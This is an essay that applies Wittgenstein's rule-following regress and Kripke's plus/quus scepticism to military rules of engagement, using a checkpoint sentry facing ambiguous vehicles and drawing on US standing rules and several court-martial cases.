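# The Rule-Following Regress and Rules of Engagement in Unforeseen Situations

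## What rules of engagement are, and what they leave to the soldier

Rules of engagement are the orders by which a state controls when, where and against whom its armed forces may use force. Soldiers receive them as a short text, often on a card, and must apply that text to whatever situation they meet. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) holds that a written rule does not fix its own application, and that any instruction for applying it must itself be applied. Rules of engagement are a hard test of this argument because a soldier may have only a few seconds to apply them, and mistakenly using or withholding force can kill.

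Suppose a sentry at a checkpoint carries a card with two rules, both close to the American standing rules: you may fire in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and you should give a warning first if there is time. The card is enough for some cars. If a passenger leans out and shoots, the sentry may shoot back, and if the driver brakes at the sign, the sentry has nothing to decide. A car that keeps coming towards the barrier without slowing down is harder. Its driver may have a bomb in the boot, worn brakes, or no idea what the sign means. The sentry knows from the card to ask whether the driver is threatening an attack, but cannot tell from the card whether this driver is.

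American forces have made both mistakes. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins 1994) compares two cases. At Beirut airport in October 1983, marine sentries who had received contradictory rules hesitated as a truck carrying a bomb approached, and 241 marines and sailors died. In Somalia in 1993, Specialist James Mowris killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later claimed that he had fired a warning shot as his rules allowed. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide. Its panel added that nobody had stated the rules clearly to the soldiers, and it blamed the chain of command for the use of warning shots against people who were suspect only because they ran. Bad instructions contributed to both incidents, so neither case counts against clear rules.

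### The definition and the chain of issue

The United States officially defines rules of engagement as "directives issued by competent military authority that delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which American forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement" with other forces they meet. Peter Konchak, an army lawyer, gives this wording in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), and the army lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) takes almost the same words from a joint publication on legal support. The Pentagon's 1989 dictionary, which Martins quoted, used the broader phrase "competent authority", which better fits limits that a president sets in person.

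The definition covers many kinds of orders. Martins's examples include an order that a bomber crew check all its targeting systems before striking a barracks next to a city, a ban on warships entering a neutral country's waters, and permission for a guard to use deadly force against saboteurs. The sentry's card belongs with the last of these. It fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the definition refers to "other forces encountered" and the driver of an unknown car is usually not a force of any kind. Martins noted that some writers would not count orders to individual soldiers as rules of engagement, but he counted them, and most later writers do too.

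In the United States, the chain begins with the Standing Rules of Engagement of June 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages redacted after a freedom-of-information request. The civilian Secretary of Defense approves these rules, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them for operations outside American territory. Regional commanders add measures for their own theatres. Each large headquarters below them then adds further rules to its operations order, which lawyers and planners draft together. The chain ends with a card that fits in a uniform pocket. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* likens the card to the smallest figure in a Russian nesting doll, and cites Martins's estimate that officers amplify the standing rules at as many as nine levels of command.

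Commanders can tighten the rules more easily than they can loosen them. A commander at any level may restrict what the Secretary has approved, as long as the Secretary is notified. Certain listed actions need the Secretary's approval, and no commander's rules may conflict with those of higher commanders.

Just Security observes that at platoon level nobody justifies or explains the rules, which arrive as a collection of "shall", "shall not" and "may". A soldier who knew the reason for a limit could try to extend it to a case that its drafters had missed, which is much harder with only the wording. The American standing rules partly address this by requiring unit commanders to make sure that their people understand, and have trained on, when and how to use force in self-defence, so the system does not rely on the card alone.

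### The law of war and the right of self-defence

Rules of engagement are policy in the form of orders, as the Lieber Institute article puts it, and not law. They are meant to keep the fighting in line with national aims when commanders cannot reach higher authority. The law of war consists of treaties and customary rules that bind all sides whatever their aims. According to *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* (Carswell, 2014), professional armies see the law as the outer boundary and national policy as usually keeping the rules of engagement well inside it.

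An attack can be lawful and still break the rules of engagement, which can be much stricter than the laws of war. In the Korean War the president and the Joint Chiefs forbade air attacks on Chinese territory from the outset because they feared a wider war. During the bombing of North Vietnam, strikes on ports, railways and fuel depots needed the approval of the Pacific commander or the president. President Nixon lifted many of those limits after the North's offensive of 1972. These decisions depended on the danger of escalation, so the same target could be off limits one year and open the next with no change in the law. But the rules should never permit an unlawful attack. They must always accord with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) insists and the standing rules themselves require.

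How tight the policy limits should be is openly disputed in Washington. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, told an assembly of generals and admirals that he wanted no more "overbearing" rules, "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". In March 2026 he promised that no "stupid rules of engagement" would hamper the operation against Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), which is mainly about Cooper's reminder to his force to protect civilians. The dispute matters a lot for civilians on the battlefield, but it does not change the sentry's difficulty. Even without any policy limits, somebody at the barrier would have to judge whether the car was a threat, and "common sense" is only a name for the ability to do that well.

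The standing rules are permissive by design, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody above them has restricted. When orders do not cover a situation, a soldier falls back on the law of war. That law forbids attacks on civilians, but the sentry does not know whether the driver is one and still has to judge.

Most cards also state that nothing on them limits the right of self-defence. Under the standing rules, which are more guarded, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, but individual soldiers may defend themselves unless their commander directs otherwise. Carswell, by contrast, writes that soldiers may always use lethal force against an imminent lethal threat. Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, blames part of the confusion on the phrase "inherent right", which the drafters took from Article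 51 of the United Nations Charter, a provision about states. He argues that many in the forces have come to believe that each soldier has a natural right of self-preservation that no commander can restrain. In his view, soldiers on operations act as agents of the state and have only the authority to use force that the state gives them.

Corn's example is First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, whom a court-martial tried in 2009 for shooting a detainee in the Iraqi desert during an unauthorised interrogation. Behenna said that the man had thrown a piece of concrete at him and lunged for his pistol. Behenna was pointing the pistol at the man's head at the time, and the appeal court held that he had lost any right to plead self-defence by committing this assault. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that a soldier in a combat zone should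 not forfeit the right merely because he had exceeded his orders. Corn agrees that the risks of a war zone differ in kind from those of a brawl at home, but holds that the legal principle is the same.

The outcome of this dispute matters less to the sentry than one might expect, because the standing rules tie the right to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent whether it belongs to the soldier or to the state. Even when the card reserves self-defence, the sentry must still judge whether one of these is present, which is the question the card had already raised.

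### The working vocabulary

Rules of engagement may authorise force because of a person's status or conduct. Under what Carswell calls status-based rules, once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything. Conduct-based rules rest on self-defence and apply to everyone. A sentry usually acts under these rules when facing a car with unknown people in it.

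A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces or against people and property they have orders to protect. The American definition also covers force that directly impedes the forces' mission, so deliberately ramming a barrier would presumably count. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent attack. Soldiers must judge it from conduct and circumstances, and lawyers and soldiers disagree about how much the term covers.

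*Positive identification* means reasonable certainty that what a soldier is about to attack is a lawful military target. An enemy tank is a target because of what it is, and a soldier may be able to identify it through a good sight. At a checkpoint, identifying a target tends to merge with judging intent, because often the only sign that a driver is a target is the threat he seems to pose.

*Escalation of force* is a graded series of warnings and lesser measures used before deadly force when there is time. The standing rules cover this in one sentence on "de-escalation", under which, when time and circumstances permit, forces should warn those who threaten them and give them a chance to withdraw or stop.

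An *unforeseen case* is a situation that a rule's drafters did not have in mind, and that the text either does not plainly cover or covers with a result they would reject. A case can surprise a soldier and still have been foreseen, as when a truck bomb astonishes a sentry whose orders deal with truck bombs in detail. The air section of the standing rules lists possibilities to consider before firing on an approaching aircraft in self-defence: it may be in distress, its crew may be lost, a hijacker may have control, or a defector may be on board. The drafters foresaw each of these cases and marked the list as incomplete. Writing in 2005, they are very unlikely to have considered an empty self-driving taxi that misreads a soldier's hand signals. If the taxi keeps rolling towards the barrier, it is unclear whose intent the sentry should judge.

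A *learned classifier* is a program, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns cases to categories and gives each assignment a score. To build one for a checkpoint, developers might collect recordings of approaching vehicles, have people label each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjust the program until its output mostly agrees with the labels. It would then give each new car a score, such as 0.8 for "attack". Somebody would have to decide beforehand which scores justify a warning, a shot at the engine or a shot at the driver.

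### Two senses of "settle"

Settling a case can mean producing an answer to it, which is easy to do. A rule that soldiers hold fire whenever no other rule applies gives an answer for every car that reaches the barrier, including the empty taxi, and so would a coin toss. A classifier also does this, because it returns a score for any input in the right format, even if nothing like it was among the training examples.

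Settling a case can also mean producing the correct answer, and then something must make that answer correct. Under the standing rules, soldiers assess whether an attack is imminent from the facts and circumstances known to them at the time. The correct answer for a given car is therefore the one the rule requires, given what the sentry could know. A sentry who fires on a car with failed brakes may have applied the rule correctly and killed an innocent person, while one who waves a bomber through on a lazy guess has misapplied it even if the bomb never goes off. If the people who wrote the rule had a case in mind, one can at least ask them or look at the examples they gave. If none of them had thought of it, it is much less obvious what the rule requires or what determines this, and it is unclear whether a text, alone or joined to a classifier, can produce the correct answer or only an answer.

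## The regress: why a rule cannot say how it is to be applied

The card leaves the sentry to judge whether a driver threatens an attack, and the obvious remedy is a fuller card. Its drafters could add a definition of hostile intent, and then a note explaining the definition. The regress argument aims to show that no added text could do the whole job:

1. A written rule is a set of signs, and people can read any set of signs in more than one way.
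2. To apply the rule correctly, a person must take it in the right way.
3. Only a further statement, an interpretation, can fix the right way of taking it.
4. This further statement is itself a set of signs.

People can also read the further statement in more than one way, so it too needs an interpretation, and so does that interpretation, without end. A sentry who had to finish interpreting before he acted would never act. And if only an interpretation can make one reading of the order right, and each interpretation depends on another in the same way, then no reading is right and no action is correct, so shooting the driver would comply with the order no better and no worse than waving him through.

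Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, because soldiers obey orders every day and courts convict some of them for disobeying. So at least one of the premises must be rejected, and much of the philosophical dispute is over which one and what should replace it.

Kant made this argument before Wittgenstein. In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he took judgement to be the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argued that logic cannot supply general instructions for judgement, because the instructions would be another rule, and using that rule would take judgement again. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but nobody can teach, so a pupil may learn many rules at school and still lack the judgement to use them. Kant made a similar point in 1793 in reply to Garve, a critic who had objected that Kant's ethics was fine in theory but did not work in practice.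 According to the encyclopedia article *Theory and practice* (2001), Kant answered that an act of judgement must always supplement a general rule.

Kant's argument shows that nobody can teach judgement by rules alone, which is less than he concluded from it. Whether people can acquire judgement in some other way, such as by working through cases with an instructor who corrects them, is a factual question about learning that the regress leaves open. Kant allowed that examples sharpen judgement in people who already have some.

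### One order and three definitions

An officer might try to remove all doubt from the order "fire only on a person who shows hostile intent" by adding definitions. Suppose a man is driving alone towards a barrier in daylight. When he is eighty metres away, a sentry raises an open palm. The driver lifts one hand from the wheel, slows from about forty kilometres an hour to twenty-five, and keeps coming.

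The officer begins with the usual definition, the threat of an imminent attack. The sentry now knows that a driver who only shouts his hatred of foreign soldiers through the window is not a target. But he still can't decide about this car, since a bomber might slow down to look harmless, and a commuter might slow down because he thinks the sentry has waved him on.

So the officer adds, "A vehicle threatens an imminent attack when it continues to approach after a clear signal to stop." That gives the sentry something to watch for, but the sentry still has to judge whether the raised palm was a clear signal. It was clear to the sentry, but the driver's lifted hand suggests that he took it for a greeting. The driver has also slowed down in response to something, so it is unclear whether he is continuing to approach in the sense the officer meant.

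The officer tries once more: "A signal is clear when a reasonable driver would understand it, and a vehicle continues to approach unless its driver brakes at once." The reasonable driver might be someone who passes through checkpoints every day or a farmer who has never seen one. The sentry does not know whether easing off the accelerator counts as braking, and he cannot see the brake lights from the front of the car. The officer has also shifted from what this driver intends to what an imaginary driver would have understood.

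Part of the sentry's trouble is that he lacks information, which has nothing to do with the regress. If he learned that the driver was a lost commuter, he would hold his fire without consulting the definitions. But suppose the driver is fleeing from robbers and means to crash through the barrier, hoping the soldiers will jump clear. The sentry could know all this and still have to decide whether it counts as an *attack*.

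The officer could also give up defining intent and write "fire on any vehicle that crosses the painted line". One can still invent doubts about this order, since the line has width and the officer has not specified whether the bumper or the front wheels must cross it. Nobody at the barrier would worry about either point, so the order would remove nearly all practical doubt about this car. But because it ignores intent, the lost commuter would die if he stopped a metre too late.

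### The pupil who adds two

The best-known version of the difficulty is in remark 185 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has taught a pupil to write series such as 0, 2, 4, 6 at the order "add 2", and the pupil has passed tests up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil thought he was going on in the same way. Repeating the old examples and explanations does not help, because he understands them just as he understood the order. He naturally takes "add 2" as most people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him with someone who, when another person points, looks in the direction from fingertip to wrist.

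The teacher will want to reply that he meant 1002 all along. Wittgenstein grants this, but denies that the teacher's mind had already gone through all the steps. To say that he meant 1002 is roughly to say that if anyone had asked him what came after 1000, he would have answered "1002". An officer can appeal to what he meant in the same way, but only for cases on which he would have had an answer. He might have had no answer about the empty self-driving taxi, or different answers on different days, and then what he meant cannot guide the sentry.

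In this passage, an imagined critic suggests that the pupil needs a fresh intuition at every step, and Wittgenstein answers that it would almost be more correct to say that a new decision is needed at every step. The philosopher Michael Dummett accused him of radical conventionalism, the view that the correct way to follow a rule is always a matter of decision. *Rule-Following* (Panjvani, 2003) discusses this view at length. If it were true, a sentry who fired would simply have decided what the order required, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that he was wrong. But Wittgenstein wrote "almost", and in remark 219 he wrote that when he obeys a rule he does not choose. He seems to have spoken of decision in order to reject the idea that an inner prompting guides each step.

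Simpler signs raise the same difficulty. Nothing in a sign-post settles whether to walk the way its finger points or the opposite way. A builder's assistant might use a table that pairs written words with pictures of stones, and learn to read it straight across. Somebody could print arrows beside the table to show this, but different arrows would pair the words and pictures differently, and people have to learn to read arrows too.

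In remark 198 the imagined critic concludes that whatever he does will accord with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". In remark 201 he states the full paradox that if one can make every course of action accord with a rule, one can also make it conflict with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict. He immediately adds that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding.

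### Which premise is false

Better signs will not help, since the finger on the sign-post is about as plain as a sign can be. Nor will it help to put the right reading in the sentry's head, as a mental picture of an attacker or an inner voice. Wittgenstein asked how a person would know how to obey the voice, which could guide him wrong as easily as right. A sentry with a mental picture of a speeding truck would still have to judge whether the slowing car resembled it in the respects that count. Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who denies that any fact fixes which rule a person follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), this sceptic raises the same objection to the idea of a general instruction engraved on the mind.

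It is also hard to deny that a person must take a rule in the right way to follow it. A sentry who misread his card and happened to hold his fire as ordered would have conformed to the order without following it. But the phrase "take it in the right way" can mislead readers into thinking that he must first put the order into other words.

Wittgenstein rejects that suggestion, and with it the claim that only a further statement can fix the right reading. He writes in remark 201 that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that we see it in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. He proposes to keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. The officer's three definitions are interpretations in this sense. A sentry who fires back at a passenger shooting at him has understood his order without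 rewording it.

Instead, the sentry has training in a custom. Wittgenstein first says that he has learned to react to a sign-post in a particular way. He sees that this may look like a mere cause, like the one that makes a dog sit when its owner says "sit", so he adds that a person goes by a sign-post only where there is a regular use of sign-posts. Giving orders, making reports and playing chess are customs too, and there could not have been just one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule. In remark 202, Wittgenstein concludes that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, so a sentry can be sure that he has followed his orders and be wrong.

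Reasons still run out at some point. A sentry asked why he took a rifle pointing at him as a threat can give a reason, and perhaps a reason for that reason, but eventually he will only be able to say "This is simply what I do". Wittgenstein calls this reaching bedrock. In remark 219 he adds that he obeys the rule "blindly". He means that a person who has mastered a rule normally applies it without first choosing among several readings, not that the person ignores the circumstances or doesn't care whether an order is lawful.

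Pettit makes a similar point through definitions in *Pettit's Wittgenstein*. Multiplication can be defined as repeated addition, but using that definition requires knowing how to add. Chains of definitions must therefore end in rules that people follow without a definition. Pettit thinks people mostly follow these basic rules by habit, while keeping what he calls standby control. If something they took for a tomato tastes spicy, they stop and think, and may decide it is a pepper. A sentry could likewise sort cars by habit and deliberate only when one does something odd. That would save him from endless interpretation, provided he notices what is odd.

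In a 1984 essay, John McDowell drew a dilemma from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. If understanding an order always means interpreting it, the regress follows and nothing counts as obeying. If understanding is only a reaction, with no interpretation, the sentry fires by reflex, and again nothing he does counts as obeying or disobeying. McDowell uses the idea of custom to avoid both results. The sentry can react without reflecting and still be following an order, because his reaction belongs to a practice of giving and obeying orders. People who take part in that practice can hear what an order means without working it out from the sounds. McDowell also holds that philosophers should not try to explain the practice in terms of bare noises and movements, because at that level there is no right or wrong to explain.

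Panjvani finds this incomplete. He agrees that the paradox reduces a premise to absurdity, but argues that an appeal to custom does not explain how people manage without that premise. Instructions and training are compatible with many ways of going on, and on his view a person's understanding of the rule does not go beyond them. The learner therefore seems to make a leap from his training to one definite action. Panjvani tries to show that this leap can be rational by describing a way of responding to instruction without interpreting or inferring.

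McDowell could reply that Panjvani is asking for an explanation of rule-following in more basic terms, which McDowell has declined to give. That seems fair if Panjvani wants a proof that 1002 comes after 1000. It is less satisfying at the checkpoint, where two well-trained sentries may react differently to the slowing car and want to know which of them is right. They are not asking for a theory of rules, and the custom in which they trained may not have settled the question.

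In *Wittgenstein* (2009), Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker deny that there is a gap between a rule and the acts that accord with it. They hold that the relation is internal, which means that neither would be what it is without the other. An order to add 2 just is an order that a person at 1000 obeys by writing 1002, and someone who does not know this does not yet know what the order is. Asking what connects the order and the act is like asking what connects a triangle with its having three sides. Baker and Hacker describe such relations as products of a practice in which people regularly act under rules. They think Wittgenstein was exposing the paradox as a mistake, and in *On Misunderstanding Wittgenstein* (2001) they argue from his notebooks that Kripke was wrong to think Wittgenstein had put it forward himself.

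Their account explains well why clear cases are clear. A sentry who wondered whether a passenger shooting at him showed hostile intent would have misunderstood the words, not offered a rival interpretation of them. The account does not settle the case of the slowing car, however, unless the practice of using the words "hostile intent" already does.

Norman Malcolm, who also rejected Kripke's scepticism, held that there can be rules only where a community shares them, and he criticised Baker and Hacker's account in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*. This dispute matters little for rules of engagement, which an army shares anyway. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss conclude from the regress that Wittgenstein gave up the idea that rules determine what words mean. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, replies that remark 198 is about rules in general,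 since its only example is a sign-post, and that its lesson is nearly the opposite, that a rule does determine what to do without the help of an interpretation. If Child were wrong about orders, a card would be only a prompt, and it would be hard to see how a court could convict a soldier for breaking it.

In *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, Lane doubts that remark 201 contains any definite theory, because he thinks the remark undermines itself. The case against the idea that every rule needs an interpretation can hold despite these disagreements about the text. Anyone who argues that nobody can follow a rule must use words and draw inferences, and expects readers to see that both are done correctly.

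### The same argument applied to "add 2"

A military lawyer could object that the regress proves too much. Its premises do not depend on war, haste or danger, so they apply to "add 2" just as they apply to the order about hostile intent. Yet schoolchildren add 2 without difficulty. If the argument casts as much doubt on simple addition as on a decision to shoot, the lawyer learns nothing from it about that decision.

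The objection succeeds against anyone who offers the regress as evidence that rules of engagement are vague. Wittgenstein would not have used it that way. He wrote that he could easily imagine a man who always checked for an abyss behind his front door before going out, but that this did not make him share the man's doubt. A sign-post sometimes leaves room for doubt, and whether it does is an empirical matter. An explanation has to remove or prevent a misunderstanding that would occur without it, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine. By this standard, the officer's first definition was useful if any of his sentries had been inclined to shoot at people for shouting.

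Remark 189 suggests two differences that can make "add 2" clearer than the sentry's order, although one can invent endless misreadings of both. One is the form of the rule. The formula y = x² gives one value of y for each value of x, so when x is 3, y is 9. When x is 3, y ≠ x² rules out only 9 and leaves every other number open. "Fire only on a person who shows hostile intent" is like y ≠ x². It forbids firing on everyone else, but it does not require the sentry to fire on a person who does show hostile intent. Even if he knew exactly what the words covered, he would still have to choose whether to fire on that person.

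The other difference is training. A formula settles the steps for people who have all been taught to work out the same value from it. If people responded to "add 3" with complete confidence but each in a different way, those words would not settle the steps for them.

An officer could test his order on this basis by showing a film of the slowing car to fifty sentries who had received the same instruction and asking each whether he would fire. If nearly all gave the same answer, the order would be clear enough for this car, even if a philosopher could still raise doubts about it. If they split evenly, the order would not be clear enough, and a further definition or more exercises might help. Neither result follows from the regress. Agreement would not prove the sentries right, since all fifty could have learned the same bad habit from the same instructor, and a court might later find that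 they had misunderstood the order.

Such a test would also cover only the circumstances in the film. Wittgenstein says a sign-post is in order if it fulfils its purpose under *normal* circumstances. Child quotes a related remark from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, that a rule for when a mistake in calculation is impossible would have to contain the phrase "in normal circumstances", and that people recognise normal circumstances but cannot describe them precisely. Orders to sentries rely on the same unwritten condition. The words on the card work as long as drivers, signals and roads are more or less as they were in training, and no drafter can list everything that has to stay the same.

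The regress therefore explains how rules guide anyone at all, and it does not prove that every order is unclear. Someone must always apply the last sentence on the card without the help of another sentence. An officer can change where definitions stop and trained response takes over, but he cannot remove that point. People adding 2 rely on trained response without noticing, but a sentry facing an unforeseen case must rely on it in circumstances that his training may never have included.

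## Why past cases do not fix the next one

Soldiers learn an order largely through examples, and any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different results in the next case. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke used it to ask what makes it true that a person has been following one of those rules rather than another. He presented the argument as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein. According to *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the answer he described.

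### Plus and quus

The example, as Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out, begins with a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everyone has some such limit, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

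x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done has the same answer under both functions. If she meant quus, she must now answer 5 to be faithful to what she meant.

The sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks which function her "+" stood for, and what fact about her makes it that one. The suggestion that she meant quus is absurd, but if it is false, she should be able to name the fact that makes it false. Kripke goes through the facts she might name, rejects each, and has the sceptic conclude that no fact distinguishes her meaning plus from her meaning nothing at all. The conclusion also covers what she means now. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains that the sceptic can ask her the same question tomorrow about today, and if she cannot answer it then, she has no fact to point to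 now.

### How this differs from the regress and from doubt about induction

The regress of interpretations concerned how the sentry should take an order he already had, whereas Kripke's sceptic starts from someone's conduct and asks which order they were following. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, separates the questions "which rule did I follow?" and "what does the rule I grasp require of me here?", and thinks the regress belongs with the second.

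Answering the sceptic would therefore still leave the problem of how to apply a rule. Wright's example is a chess player who knows exactly when the rules allow castling. To apply the rule, he must see that his king and rook have not moved and the other conditions hold, and then conclude that he may castle. If drawing a conclusion always means following a rule of inference, he must apply that rule too, which takes another inference, and so on without end.

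Ordinary doubt about induction, associated with David Hume, concerns evidence. The sun has always risen, and the doubter asks whether this is a good reason to expect it to rise tomorrow. Whether it does will be a fact, and he can wait to find out. Kripke's sceptic allows the woman perfect recall of everything she has ever done, thought and felt, and argues that she still could not show that she meant plus. Waiting would not help her, because her next answer would only be one more piece of behaviour. The sceptic concludes that there was no fact about what she meant, since someone who knew all the relevant facts could not find one. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) therefore treats the problem as one about whether meaning is possible, not about the limits of our knowledge.

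But one step of the argument resembles a familiar puzzle about induction. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Until that date, everything correctly called green is also grue, so past use of "green" fits both meanings. Wright points out that if the sceptic claims past use gives no rational ground for preferring one meaning, he is assuming that nobody can solve Goodman's riddle. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that Kripke called the problem "a new form of scepticism" while comparing it with the work of Hume, Goodman and others.

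### Two rules at one checkpoint

Suppose that a platoon has run a checkpoint for three months under the order "search every vehicle". Its log records nine hundred searches, all of cars, vans and lorries with a driver at the wheel and an ordinary errand. An observer could describe this conduct by either of two rules:

- The broad rule is to search everything that carries people or goods along the road.
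- The narrow rule is to search every motor vehicle that a driver brings to the barrier on ordinary business, and to wave everything else through.

The rules give the same result for all nine hundred vehicles, but they would give different results for an ambulance carrying a patient, a horse cart or a driverless truck. Observing another thousand cars would not help the observer choose between the rules. Seeing how an ambulance is treated would eliminate some of them, but some of those that remain would still give different results for fire engines.

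Nobody would seriously propose quus, but an officer might reasonably want either the broad rule or the narrow one for most of the cases. A horse cart can carry a bomb, and a search can cause a patient's death. For three months, half the platoon could have been following the broad rule and the other half the narrow one without anyone noticing.

The lieutenant could settle the matter over the radio, but that would be a new order. Suppose a sentry waved the ambulance through before the lieutenant spoke, and it had a bomb inside. A court would want to know whether the sentry disobeyed the order he had, and that depends on which rule the order expressed at the time. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about which rule it expressed.

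### Past conduct, instructions and simplicity

Past conduct fits both rules, and remembered images don't decide between them either. Even if the lieutenant recalls picturing the search of a bus when he gave the order, that imagined case adds no more than a real one would, as Wright argues about such memories, and the number of cases is still finite.

So the lieutenant needs to remember a general thought that covers cases he did not picture. Perhaps he said to himself, "I mean every vehicle, without exception." The sceptic will ask what he meant by "vehicle". Wright gives an example with colours. A man tries to show that he meant green, not grue, by recalling that he never meant a word that would keep applying to a thing only if the thing changed colour. The sceptic replies that by "colour" the man meant "schmolor", and a thing that turns from green to blue on the chosen date keeps the same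 schmolor. His thought is therefore compatible with his having meant grue. A general thought excludes the unwanted rule only if its own words already have the right meaning, which is what the sceptic has challenged.

Another candidate is a special experience of meaning addition by "plus", as distinctive as a headache. Wright thinks Kripke's reply is decisive. A feeling has no content that could bear on endless new sums. The woman would also have to remember which meaning went with the feeling, and that memory is what is in dispute.

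Simplicity seems more promising, since plus is simpler than quus and the broad rule is shorter than the narrow one. Kripke answers that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be about. Wright objects that this "gets everything back to front", because the sceptic is not entitled to say that there is no such fact until he has completed his argument.

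Wright has a different reservation, that simplicity misdescribes how people know what they themselves mean. The woman does not infer from her old sums that addition best explains them. An outsider does have to infer the rule this way. A replacement sentry who has only read the log could reasonably guess that the platoon follows the broad rule, but he could be wrong, since officers do not always mean the simplest rule that fits.

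### Dispositions

A person's dispositions extend to cases that have not happened. Last week the woman would have answered 125 if asked for 68 + 57, and the platoon would have responded in some way to an ambulance. Kripke makes three objections to the tempting view that the rule a person follows is the one that matches what he would do.

One of Kripke's objections to explaining rule-following by dispositions is that dispositions are finite. Addition covers all numbers, including some too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and nobody is disposed to give their sum. Boghossian is not convinced. He would probably die on the way to Alpha Centauri, yet it still seems true that if he survived, he would call any horses there "horse". Physicists likewise rely on laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. He admits that such idealisations have limits.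 A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but nobody credits tortoises with that ability, and nobody has a general account of which idealisations are legitimate. He concludes that neither Kripke nor his opponents have proved their point.

Sentries at a checkpoint may have no settled disposition about a driverless truck, and what they would do might depend on who was on duty and what had happened in the past hour. This gap matters far more there than the infinity of possible cases, because the platoon will meet only a limited number of vehicles.

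Kripke's next objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Boghossian gives the example of a man who, on a dark night, calls a horse-like cow "horse". If the word meant whatever he was disposed to apply it to, it would mean "horse or cow", and he would have made no mistake. Similarly, tired sentries might wave through vans at four in the morning that they would search at noon. If their dispositions fixed the rule, it would contain an exception for those vans, and no sentry could break it.

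The natural repair is to count only what people would do under good conditions. Fred Dretske chose the conditions under which a person first learned the word, and other writers chose conditions in which the mind works as evolution shaped it to. Boghossian argues that nobody can specify suitable conditions without using the ideas of belief and meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain. What a person takes a thing to be depends on what else he believes. A man might call a currawong (an Australian bird) a magpie because he thinks only magpies live nearby, or because he thinks the Pope has said it is one. The conditions would have to exclude every belief that could lead to such a mistake, and there is no end to such beliefs.

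An army does not need to explain meaning in other terms, so an officer could say in ordinary words that he counts only what rested sentries would do in daylight. But he would choose those conditions because sentries apply the order correctly in them, and he can know that only if he already knows what the order requires.

The remaining objection is that dispositions concern what a person *will* do, while a rule concerns what they *should* do. If the woman meant addition and intends to keep to what she meant, she should answer 125, but she may not, because she might be tired or careless. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," Kripke writes. Wright agrees, and compares understanding to an ability, which a person can have and still fail to exercise properly. He distinguishes fitting one's behaviour to a rule from behaving in a way that the rule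 happens to describe.

Pettit adds that a rule must be able to guide the person who follows it. Asking whether a simple robot has classified something correctly requires a standard for its output, but a person following a rule also tries to meet the standard. A disposition only moves him one way or the other and gives him no standard to try to meet.

Boghossian doubts that the contrast between "will" and "should" is enough to refute every dispositional theory. If one could say, without mentioning meaning, when a person's faculties were working properly, then what that person would do in that state might be what they ought to do. His main objection to these theories is the problem of error. He also rejects Colin McGinn's proposal that the relevant kind of correctness consists in meaning now what one meant earlier. Even the crudest dispositional theory could satisfy this requirement, he replies,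 because one can always ask whether a person's dispositions have stayed the same. He holds that whether a use is correct depends on what the word means at the time of that use.

### The community answer

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone does. Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree often enough with the answers Smith is inclined to give. The community then accepts that it can generally rely on Jones's sums. Considered alone, Jones could never be wrong, because there would be nothing to compare his answers with except his own inclinations.

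This fairly describes how a new sentry joins a platoon. The others watch him, correct him when he departs from what they would do, and stop watching once he rarely needs correcting. It also explains why the driverless truck is awkward for them, since they have no shared response to it and so no basis for correcting anyone.

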